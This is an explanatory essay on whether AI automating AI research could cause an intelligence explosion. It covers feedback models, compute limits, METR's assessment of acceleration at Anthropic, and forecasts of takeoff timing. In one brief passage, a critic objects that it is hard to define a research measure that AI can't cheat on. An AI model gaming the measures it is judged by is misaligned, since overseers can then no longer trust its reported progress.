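In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reply that the explosion may not follow. Each machine may be better at research than the last, but the remaining improvements may be harder to find, and a lab may run short of something intelligence can't supply, such as chips. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes the outcome as a contest between better researchers and diminishing returns.

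### A model of the feedback

Software efficiency is the amount of useful AI work a lab can get from a fixed set of chips. Suppose that efficiency, S, depends on all the research effort so far, E, in this way:

S = E^r

Efficiency, S, and cumulative research effort, E, both start at 1, and r is the returns to research, or the number of times S doubles when E doubles. To double S, researchers must multiply E by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before.

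Now suppose that AI does all the research. When software becomes twice as efficient, the lab can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so effort accumulates twice as fast. The next doubling needs 2^(1/r) times the effort at twice the speed, which changes the time it takes by a factor of

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If the first doubling takes four months, ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times as efficient, take the following times.

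| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 19 months | 98 months |
| 1 | Same length | 4 months | 40 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 6 weeks | 25 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 5 days | 13 months |

At r = 1, growth in the number of AI researchers cancels out the growing difficulty of the research. If r is higher, the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty, and progress accelerates. If r is lower, progress continues but slows down.

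Progress can speed up gradually even if r is above 1. If the first doubling takes four months and r is 1.2, software is about 11 times as efficient after a year, compared with eight times if every doubling took four months. Outsiders might not notice the difference. Even with r below 1, a change could be sudden if the early doublings were fast enough. If the first took a week, ten doublings at r = 0.8 would take less than six months.

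When r is above 1, the formula also gives infinitely many doublings in a finite time, about 14 months at r = 2. Real software can't become infinitely efficient, so r would have to fall at some point.

The formula assumes that twice as many researchers work twice as fast, which is optimistic because they may duplicate work or wait for each other's results. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, allow for this by changing the factor to 2^(p(1/r − 1)). Their middle estimate for p is 0.3, so doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 23% faster. The dividing line stays at r = 1, but progress accelerates less. With p = 0.3, ten doublings take 34 months at r = 1.2 and 26 months at r = 2.

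### How large is r?

When growth is steady, r is roughly the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that AI software becomes three times as efficient each year, meaning that a given level of capability takes a third of the computing power it took the year before. Research staff and chips also roughly triple each year, so r is about 1, which is the dividing line.

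Their paper also lists other estimates of software progress. If research effort triples each year, these imply very different values of r.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Initial training of small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold | Initial training at frontier scale | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | Initial training | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 1.1 |
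| 10-fold | All stages of development | 2.1 |

Davidson and Houlden start instead from a study of image-recognition software, whose efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of research effort. They then adjust this figure for a scenario in which AI does the research and the number of chips stays fixed.

| Consideration | r after the adjustment |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also produces more capable AI researchers | 2.8 |
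| Labs also improve models after their initial training | 4 |
| The supply of chips for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can't pick off easy gains at new scales of hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software matures | 1.2 |

They consider values of r from 0.4 to 3.6 plausible, which gives about a 60% chance that r is above 1. The adjustments are much larger than the gap between 1.2 and 1, and several are guesses. A reader would expect clear acceleration without the last adjustment, but none if the last two were slightly larger.

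Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, think similar evidence suggests that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, are more cautious. They estimated r for image recognition, language models and reinforcement learning, in which AI learns from rewards. Their ranges fell on both sides of 1, and they consider the available measures of research effort and its results very imperfect. They want experiments instead of more historical estimates.

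In 2026, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also doubted that an explosion was likely. They found that each unit of AI progress had cost more research money than the last, and concluded that ideas in AI research were probably getting harder to find.

That would make r smaller, but not necessarily less than 1. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), the best-known study of the problem, showed that doubling the density of computer chips every two years takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Over about 45 years, the number of researchers doubled a little over four times and density doubled about 22 times, so r for chip density was around 5. Even though each researcher achieved less, AI doing the same research could have made progress accelerate if the number of AI researchers had grown in proportion to chip density.

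Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* disputes the interpretation of such figures. Bloom and colleagues infer research productivity from how fast a technology improves and how many people work on it, and don't directly observe how hard the ideas were to find. If productivity fell for another reason, such as badly organised research, AI researchers might avoid part of the problem.

### The first jump and the ceiling

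The length of the first doubling matters as much as r. Davidson and Houlden consider AI that can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. The company would have 900 times as much research labour but the same number of chips.

Five AI researchers, when asked directly, gave answers implying that software progress would be about 10 times as fast on average. When they estimated separate sources of improvement, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, the figure rose to 28. A simple economic model gave 15. Davidson and Houlden settled on a middle estimate of 8, with a range from 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI would already have made some of the easiest improvements.

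They think AI software has recently doubled about every three months, counting gains in capability as well as cost. If progress became eight times as fast, the first doubling would take 11 days. With r at 1.2 and p at 0.3, ten doublings would take about three months. They would take 13 months if the initial speed-up were twofold, and less than a month if it were 32-fold. Whether the last step would be sudden therefore depends on the initial speed-up as well as r, so people who agree about r may still disagree about how sudden it would be.

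This calculation leaves out the limit on how efficient software can become. Davidson and Houlden estimate that limit by comparing AI with the human brain. If the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, 30 years of learning takes about 10^24 operations. They assume that training the first fully automated AI researchers takes 10^28 operations, which would leave room for a 10,000-fold improvement before AI learned as efficiently as people.

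They think AI could then go much further, because it could learn from better data and wouldn't be limited by the physical layout of a brain. Overall, they put the ceiling between 6 and 16 factors of ten away. This is among their least certain estimates, and they say it involves a lot of guesswork.

In the model, r falls steadily as software improves, reaching zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way to the ceiling. Progress would therefore be slowing for most of the way, although software could still be improving faster than today during much of the slowdown.

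Davidson and Houlden ran many simulations with different values for these quantities. They found about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress at least three years of recent AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that they would compress at least ten. Three years of recent progress is roughly the difference between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. The simulations assume that nobody pauses for safety or legal checks. They also hold the number of chips fixed, so they probably underestimate how fast progress would be.

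### Davidson's three-year takeoff

Davidson's 2023 model starts earlier, when AI can do 20% of cognitive work, and includes growth in chips and investment. Davidson ranks AI systems by *effective compute*, the computing power used to train them, adjusted for improvements in software. He thought AI able to do all cognitive work might need between 10 and a billion times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of it, with about 10,000 times most likely.

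In the model, developers cross this gap by spending more, buying better chips and improving software. At some point investors realise how valuable AI will be, and spending grows faster. Meanwhile, AI does more and more of the software and chip research, so developers cross the last part of the gap much faster than its size suggests. The typical simulation took about three years to go from 20% to 100%.

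A rough calculation shows why Davidson expected superintelligence less than a year after that. Suppose that by the time AI can do all cognitive work, doubling software efficiency takes 4 million years of human research, a hundred times his estimate for 2020s software. A lab with enough chips to train such an AI could run about 100 million copies of it on a tenth of those chips. If the copies worked perfectly in parallel, they would finish the research in about two weeks.

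The model has 16 main inputs and about 50 others, many of them educated guesses. Some cautious combinations of inputs remove the acceleration altogether. The result also depends on whether those 100 million AI researchers could work or would mostly wait for chips.

### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power for experiments and other work that didn't go directly into a released model, and 10% for the final training of its models. If the number of chips stays fixed, a thousand times as many researchers would each have about a thousandth of the computing power.

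*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) argues that whether the last step is sudden depends on how well research labour can replace computing power. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*. When it is below 1, the scarcer input eventually limits progress. For example, suppose labour and computing power matter equally at first, and then labour grows 900-fold while computing power stays the same. With an elasticity below 1, the fixed computing power would limit how much the extra labour could speed up research.

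| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in effective research |
|---|---|
| 0.67 | 3.7-fold |
| 1 | 30-fold |
| 2 | 240-fold |

For his 2023 model, Davidson took an elasticity of 0.67 from similar economic cases. At that value, even unlimited labour couldn't increase research more than fourfold. Davidson and Houlden use 1 instead, and their figure for the initial speed-up is 15 rather than 30 because they also allow for researchers getting in each other's way.

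Labour could probably replace some computing power, because researchers with more time can design experiments more carefully and choose the most informative ones. When the AI Futures Project asked people who research AI what would happen if they had a tenth of the computing power, they said their progress would be about 40% slower, which suggests that progress doesn't depend on computing power alone. But they were imagining a tenfold cut, and AIs doing the research might face a cut of several hundredfold.

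Whitfill and Wu tried to settle the question by looking at how labs' mix of labour and computing power changed with the relative prices of the two. Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive. One difficulty is that nobody knows whether useful experiments must grow with the largest training runs. If researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, better software lets them run more and more of them on the same chips, but if they need experiments close to the size of a frontier model, they can run only a few.

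Fixed hardware could also limit which discoveries are useful. Past improvements in training have helped large models much more than small ones, so some of the efficiency gains that researchers credit to better software depended on having more chips. AI researchers might therefore invent methods that work only on computers nobody has built yet. Another possible explanation, from Cunningham and colleagues, is that researchers expected to have more chips soon, so they mostly looked for methods suited to larger models. In that case, AI researchers with fixed hardware could look for methods suited to the chips they have.

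### Training time

A better method doesn't improve the AI doing the research until the lab puts it to use, which can require training a new model. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore includes the delay between an improvement and the resulting rise in research productivity, which helps determine how quickly the feedback appears. If every new generation took three months to train, a lab could have at most four generations a year, however quickly its researchers found new ideas. The five-day doubling in the earlier example would then require improvements that work without full retraining.

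Eth and Davidson answer that better software also makes training and experiments more efficient, so both can get shorter as research speeds up. A lab that needs half the computing power to train a model can train the same model in half the time, but then it can't use that improvement to make the model more capable.

Davidson and Houlden added training time to their simulations. If the pace of progress would otherwise have doubled after five doublings of software efficiency, it now doubles after six, because the extra doubling goes toward shortening training. This hardly changed the chance of making three years of progress in one year.

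Some delays are harder to shorten because one result has to come before the next. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that historical estimates of r aren't enough to predict an explosion if there is a limit to how much research can usefully happen at once. The outcome then also depends on how quickly better technology raises that limit. Faster thinking would speed up a long chain of reasoning, but it wouldn't shorten the experiments needed between steps.

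### The least automated task

People may still have to do some kinds of research work after AI has taken over the rest. Suppose AI does its share instantly, while people do the remainder at their usual speed. Research can then be at most twice as fast if AI does half the work, ten times as fast if it does 90%, and a hundred times as fast if it does 99%.

Important work that only people can do slows the feedback, but it can also make the end more sudden. Going from no automation to 90% makes research ten times as fast, and going from 90% to 99% makes it ten times as fast again. If AI learned to do the last few tasks within a short time, a long period of modest gains could end in a large jump. Christiano's argument for gradual progress is weaker here, because better assistants might speed up research only a little until it no longer had to wait for human decisions.

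The limit may also change more gradually than this example suggests. People could spend more of their time on the remaining tasks, or use AI to make their decisions easier. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* points out that feedback can be strong while people remain heavily involved, if the lab can evaluate and use AI's contributions efficiently.

Cunningham and colleagues think uneven automation will probably cause *growth spurts*, in which progress accelerates until it is limited by something AI can't improve. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same. If AI makes one of them almost free but can't improve the other, total costs fall by only about half. Some processes also have limited room for improvement. If a piece of software already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, nobody can make it more than twice as fast.

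A spurt could also be narrow. AI might become extremely good at improving code when the results are easy to test, without becoming much better at running a company or treating patients. Research on AI software could then accelerate with little effect on the economy.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) argues that AI has improved so quickly in mathematics because computers can check the answers. He argues that AI research is similar, because a lab can measure whether a new method trains a better model without understanding why it works. He also thinks many improvements come from combining known ideas, which AI could do far more persistently than people.

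One critic, Cindy Wu, objected that the hard part is defining a measure that captures general ability and that AI can't cheat on. Patel (2026) replies in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that a lab could measure how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 can work out general relativity. He adds that methods invented for one task have often turned out to work for many others. The *transformer*, the design behind today's language models, began as a way to improve translation.

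Patel accepts that data is a serious constraint. He helped fund a comparison of training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, which found that data explained more of the progress in initial training than model design did. But most of the improvement came from filtering text better and generating artificial examples, which AI researchers can do without being experts in medicine or law. Cunningham and colleagues are less sure how far this can go, since the gain from filtering may be one-time. They think AI could help produce the data used in later stages of training, although researchers are only beginning to learn how to do that well.

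### Is the feedback strong enough now?

The simple formula assumes that doubling software efficiency doubles research effort, which isn't true while people still do much of the work. Cunningham and colleagues therefore calculate how much software gains would have to raise research productivity today for progress to sustain its own acceleration. They estimate that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If r is 1, those points would have to roughly double research productivity, or raise it by about 15% per point.

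Claude Opus 4.8, released in 2026, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in early 2025. Anthropic's staff estimated that a Claude model from 2026 made them about four times as productive. Even if all of that gain came after early 2025, productivity would have risen only about 9% per point. The researchers think fourfold is probably too high, and reaching the threshold would have required about a tenfold speed-up.

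They conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough, but expect it to strengthen as AI does more of the research. The threshold depends on r. If r were 2, the threshold would be about 8% per point, and Anthropic's fourfold estimate would put the company just above it.

### Software, chip design and chip production

The feedback so far involves only software. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, distinguish it from two others, in which AI improves chip technology and helps produce more chips. The three run at very different speeds:

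- **Software.** A lab can sometimes use an improvement the day it finds it, and needs no new equipment. This is the loop that could produce a jump within weeks or months.
- **Chip technology.** AI designs better chips, which then run more AI. A new design still has to go through manufacturing and testing, so one cycle usually takes many months or longer.
- **Chip production.** AI and the money it earns help build more factories. Factories and their machines take years to build, at least until robots can do much of the construction.

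A software jump would have to happen mostly on existing chips. If it ended early, AI could still speed up progress by improving chips and increasing their supply, but the takeoff would probably last years. Rivals and governments would also have more warning, because a factory under construction is easier to spot than a new training method.

The loops can also strengthen one another. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) describes how research in one field makes research in other fields more productive, and how higher output pays for more research. Diminishing returns in software might then matter less, because better software would help design chips, which would run more AI software researchers. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower. A loop is already running inside individual companies, where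 better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips.

### How rivalry changes the feedback

Competition strengthens that company-level loop if it brings in more money, because labs then have more chips for experiments and for running AI researchers.

But competition also divides those chips among labs. Davidson and Houlden's model doesn't include rival labs, but we can use its equations to estimate the effect. With their middle estimates, the speed of research is proportional to the amount of computing raised to the power of 0.6, if a lab uses the extra chips both for experiments and for running AI researchers. The table compares each lab's speed with that of a single lab that has all the chips, assuming the labs split them equally and share nothing.

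| Labs | Total chips unchanged | Rivalry doubles total chips | Rivalry quadruples total chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66% | 100% | 152% |
| 4 | 44% | 66% | 100% |

Two rivals therefore have to attract twice as many chips between them as a single lab would for either to move as fast as that lab. If they attract no more than the single lab would, ten doublings at r = 1.2 take 52 months instead of 34. Nobody knows how many of today's chips exist because of rivalry, so we can't tell which column is closest to reality.

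If labs shared every discovery immediately and never repeated each other's work, together they could move about as fast as one lab with all the chips. Any extra chips that rivalry brought in would then speed up the whole field. Secrecy slows progress most when labs draw on the same limited supply of chips and use them to run the same experiments.

The feedback also changes how large an advantage a head start gives. Suppose one lab automates its research seven months before another, both then follow the simple formula with the first doubling taking four months, and neither learns from the other. When the leader's software is about a thousand times as efficient as when it started, its advantage over the follower depends heavily on r.

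| r | Leader's efficiency, compared with the follower's |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.3 times |
| 1 | 3.4 times |
| 1.2 | 17 times |
| 2 | 300 times |

When r is below 1, the follower nearly catches up in efficiency even though it stays seven months behind. When r is well above 1, a seven-month lead could give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, unless the follower can copy the leader's discoveries.

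## Is AI already speeding up AI research, and what do forecasters conclude?

AI research at Anthropic has probably sped up, and AI is probably the main reason. The best evidence comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests frontier models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models about twice as fast that month as between March 2024 and October 2025. Before the assessment came out, though, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Forecasters disagree about whether the acceleration will continue, which is the most important question for how sudden the last step will be.

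### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff studied Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They interviewed about 15 key employees and saw data on headcount, computing power, training methods, spending on AI agents and how much code teams wrote. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR didn't ask to try Anthropic's unreleased models itself.

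METR measured progress mainly with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The new rate is about 29 points a year (dprkay, 2026, *dprkay's Shortform*), so the old rate was about 15.

These scores include models the public has never used. Three of them, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic had already estimated a 1.7-fold acceleration when it released its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure is higher because METR added newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

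The result also depends on the method. Other ways of analysing the scores gave METR figures from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Its staff disagreed about how to interpret the evidence. Most of those who worked on the project settled on about 2, but they wouldn't be surprised if the truth were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The public index shows much less change. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the frontier had risen 14 points a year since September 2024. The highest score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra thirteen months later, or about 16 points a year. The index leaves out unreleased models, so it could miss a recent acceleration. Anthropic could also have sped up without moving the frontier much if it was catching up with OpenAI for part of that time.

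### Was it more computing power?

METR saw Anthropic's figures for many kinds of training and was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause the acceleration. Anthropic uses more computing power to train its models every year, which makes them better even if nothing else changes. But it did so before October 2025 too, so the older trend already includes that effect. Computing power could explain the acceleration only if it had started to grow faster.

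If that is right, other kinds of progress must have sped up by more than the overall figure suggests. Suppose computing power used to account for half of Anthropic's progress. If that half hasn't sped up, the other half must be 2.8 times as fast for overall progress to be 1.9 times as fast. METR had thought a large acceleration unlikely, both for this reason and because research usually gets harder as it advances.

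METR's finding applies only to computing power for training. Anthropic could also have run more experiments or hired more researchers, and METR warns that it may have underestimated causes other than AI. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026 to AI, but considered that estimate very uncertain.

If AI accounted for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, it contributed 0.72. Without that contribution, progress would still have been about 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI made it about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. This estimate leaves out any help AI was already giving before October 2025.

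### A delayed effect of reasoning models?

Another possible cause is a change in how Anthropic trains its models. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the frontier of public models also began to advance about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. These models learn through large-scale reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. Anthropic's rate of improvement didn't increase until late 2025, also by a factor of about two.

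AI agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's acceleration. If Anthropic sped up a year later because it made the same change in training, AI may have had little to do with that either. Each company seems to have sped up once. The frontier as a whole hasn't become four times as fast as it was before 2024, as we might expect it to if its speed had doubled twice.

Epoch AI found some evidence for the importance of reasoning models. On three measures of capability, the data best fit a separate trend for reasoning models, which started with a jump and then rose two to three times as fast as the trend for other models. A fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration.

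METR partly agrees with this explanation, since it thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. But its 80% figure applies to October 2026, and by then Anthropic's models were much better at research. If Anthropic has only switched to a better kind of training, its progress should settle at the new rate, but if AI is driving it, progress should keep getting faster as the models improve. METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, though it couldn't publish enough evidence for outsiders to judge them.

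### A jump or a steeper trend?

Much of the increase came with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in the spring of 2026. It was the first in a family of models larger than the Opus family, previously the company's best. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above Anthropic's earlier trend, or about five months of progress at the old rate. But Claude Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, was only about one point above the same trend. One explanation is that the larger model size produced a single jump, and that Anthropic's methods hadn't yet improved much faster than before.

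Early estimates of the acceleration varied widely because they relied so heavily on this one model. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives a range of 1.86 to 4.28. It also converts the model's score into a *time horizon* of 87 hours, meaning that the model has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person that long. Todd made a similar conversion and got about 40 hours. METR's tests contained too few longer tasks, so it could say only that an early version of the model had a horizon of at least 16 hours.

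Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see a single jump at Mythos and no change in the rate of progress. The unreleased models make that less likely because the newer ones keep improving too quickly. dprkay finds that a jump followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as the old one also fits the data well. That would still mean AI research has sped up, but by less than METR's main figure.

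### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's employees think AI helps them far more than this. In informal polls on Slack, people using the company's most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, the average for Claude Mythos 5 was about half that.

METR considered the polls very weak evidence because employees had answered quickly and a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual workers do. If AI makes a researcher 12 times as fast at half of their work and doesn't help with the other half, they still need about 54% of the original time, so they are only about 1.8 times as productive. They may then spend some of the time they save waiting for experiments.

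People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a trial METR published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in an earlier risk report, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and their framing could have influenced the answers.

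Better AI has made such trials harder to run. In a later version of the experiment, METR (2026) found that 30% to 50% of programmers were keeping some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. Those are probably the tasks where AI helps most, so the trial is likely to underestimate AI's effect.

Another approach is to count the code that programmers add to the company's systems. Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, estimated from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. His estimate assumes that each line is as useful and concise as code people wrote before 2025, but AI may write longer code or make it easy to build things nobody needs. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree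 with his conclusion.

### What AI can do without help

The acceleration so far comes mainly from people using AI as an assistant. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but is much worse at choosing goals. Staff likewise told METR that AI's independent contributions were still small, though METR saw signs that they would soon matter more.

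Anthropic tracks this shift with an automation index, which it described in September 2026. By this measure, Claude "led" less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February and 26% in August. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading it, so the index measures delegation more than the speed of research.

Todd extended Anthropic's figures and found that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and could be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. These dates depend on the curve used. If we treat the February figure as 1%, a straight line has Claude leading about half the work in February 2027 and all of it in early 2028, while an S-shaped curve through the same two points gives 92% by February 2027. Either curve could flatten if the remaining tasks are the hardest to automate.

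OpenAI's figures show that its AI agents still often need human help. In September 2026, the company announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which works under human direction and can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

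Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such figures contradict the forecasts of imminent superintelligence. Researchers build benchmarks from tasks that a computer can score as a success or a failure, and real work is messier. Data from inside OpenAI and Google suggest that the tasks AI can handle at work are much shorter than those it can handle in tests. Naam also finds that the gap is growing. From June to October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's AI could handle with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than AI 2027 or an extension of METR's measurements predicted.

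METR accepts part of this criticism. Its estimate of a doubling applies to well-specified tasks, and METR warns that Anthropic's index may overstate progress on messier work. But it found that the index has sometimes understated growth in AI's effects outside the lab.

Naam's evidence doesn't directly contradict the acceleration at Anthropic, because he uses little data from that company, which hasn't published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. AI can also speed up a research team even if it needs frequent instructions and can't finish a long project alone. His argument is stronger against forecasts that simply extend time horizons until AI can do years of work unaided.

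### Missing evidence and a share sale

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public. METR could disclose that its conclusions depended on missing evidence, but often couldn't describe that evidence. METR concedes that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts by saying that explaining exactly what was driving the acceleration would help other developers go faster. His statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), added that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, although it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

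Anthropic also had a financial interest in the result, because investors might pay more for a company whose research is accelerating. It was planning to sell shares to the public later in November, in what could be the largest such sale ever, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it free use of their models.

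However, the company's earlier statements don't fit a simple attempt to exaggerate. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa describes a private version that was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. It concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

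Anthropic's safety policy treats a large acceleration as a warning sign, so a low figure could also be convenient for the company. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed little catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't giving its official view, thought that Anthropic had crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" by the time the assessment came out.

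The result surprised some people who had studied the question closely. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team hadn't expected a substantial one. Mowshowitz thought they should have expected one, since the companies had been reporting similar figures for months.

### When the last stretch might start

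After METR's assessment, many forecasters expected AI to automate AI research sooner, and so expected the takeoff to start sooner. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) changed his mind strongly because AI was already better at research, and improving faster, than he had realised. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he adds that companies could stop, the estimates could be wrong, or progress could hit an unexpected limit. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about this several times during the assessment.

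Before METR's assessment, some companies expected the takeoff to start soon. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In May 2026, The Decoder reported that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of AI building its own successor without human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028.

Anthropic predicted "powerful AI", able to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* estimated about a 6% chance of that, but a more than 50% chance of AI at least this capable within ten years.

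Large groups of forecasters have mostly given later dates for more demanding achievements. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and *superforecasters*, people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions. Its definition of AGI requires AI to outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has warned that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

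Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, hosts questions about two AI milestones. A "weakly general" AI must pass a fixed set of tests, which include holding a conversation in which it passes for human and playing an old video game. To reach the harder milestone, an AI must also be able to direct a robot to assemble a complicated model car.

| Forecast | What would arrive | When | Does it allow for a slowdown? |
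|---|---|---|---|
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | AI that fully takes over its own improvement | Possibly within a year | No, it extends the trend |
| Todd, 2026 | Nearly full automation of Anthropic's research | End of 2027 | No, it extends the trend |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 | No, it is the company's target |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 | Yes |
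| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI, including robotics | October 2032 | Yes |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI | 2047 | Yes, but it assumes arrival before 2100 |
| Experts, spring 2026 | AGI | 2050 | Yes, but it assumes arrival before 2100 |

Metaculus and the institute ask when something will actually happen, so a forecaster who expects governments or companies to slow development should give a later date. Someone extending a trend usually leaves that possibility out. Todd and a superforecaster could therefore agree about how fast the technology can develop and still give different dates, although this alone is unlikely to explain a 20-year gap. The institute's panel is also forecasting something far broader than the automation of research at one company.

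The institute's dates of 2047 and 2050 are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which makes them earlier than they would otherwise be. The panel's median estimate was an 80% chance that most of its members would agree by 2100 that AGI existed, so the dates leave out the remaining 20%.

### How long it might last

An earlier start doesn't necessarily mean a shorter takeoff. Davidson changed his view of an intelligence explosion only moderately after reading METR's assessment. He divides the feedback into three links: more capable AI leads to more research labour, more labour leads to more effective research, and more research leads to more capable AI.

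He now thinks capability affects the amount of useful research labour much more strongly than he previously thought, because moderate gains in index scores seem to have increased that labour a lot. He changed his mind less about how much the extra labour helps when the supply of chips is fixed. Research has already sped up about twofold without a shortage of computing power, which he thinks rules out some economists' most pessimistic views, though a shortage could still appear later.

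A twofold speed-up is compatible with a fairly low ceiling on how much extra labour can accelerate research. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.67, the cautious value from the previous section, researchers would need about six times as much labour to double their effective research, and even unlimited labour could only quadruple it. Anthropic's experience so far therefore doesn't show whether a takeoff would soon slow down for lack of chips or keep accelerating.

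Davidson also thinks some recent progress came from research becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning. That would mean the same research effort now produces more improvement than he had assumed. Someone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration should put more weight on this explanation, since something must have caused it. Either way, Davidson considers an explosion somewhat more likely than he did before, though far from inevitable.

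Few forecasters give a direct estimate of the length of the takeoff, and those who do measure different intervals.

| Forecast | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, published in 2025 | AI that surpasses the best programmers | Superintelligence | About nine months |
| Patel, 2026 | AI that matches the best AI researchers | AI that matches the best experts in every field | About two years |
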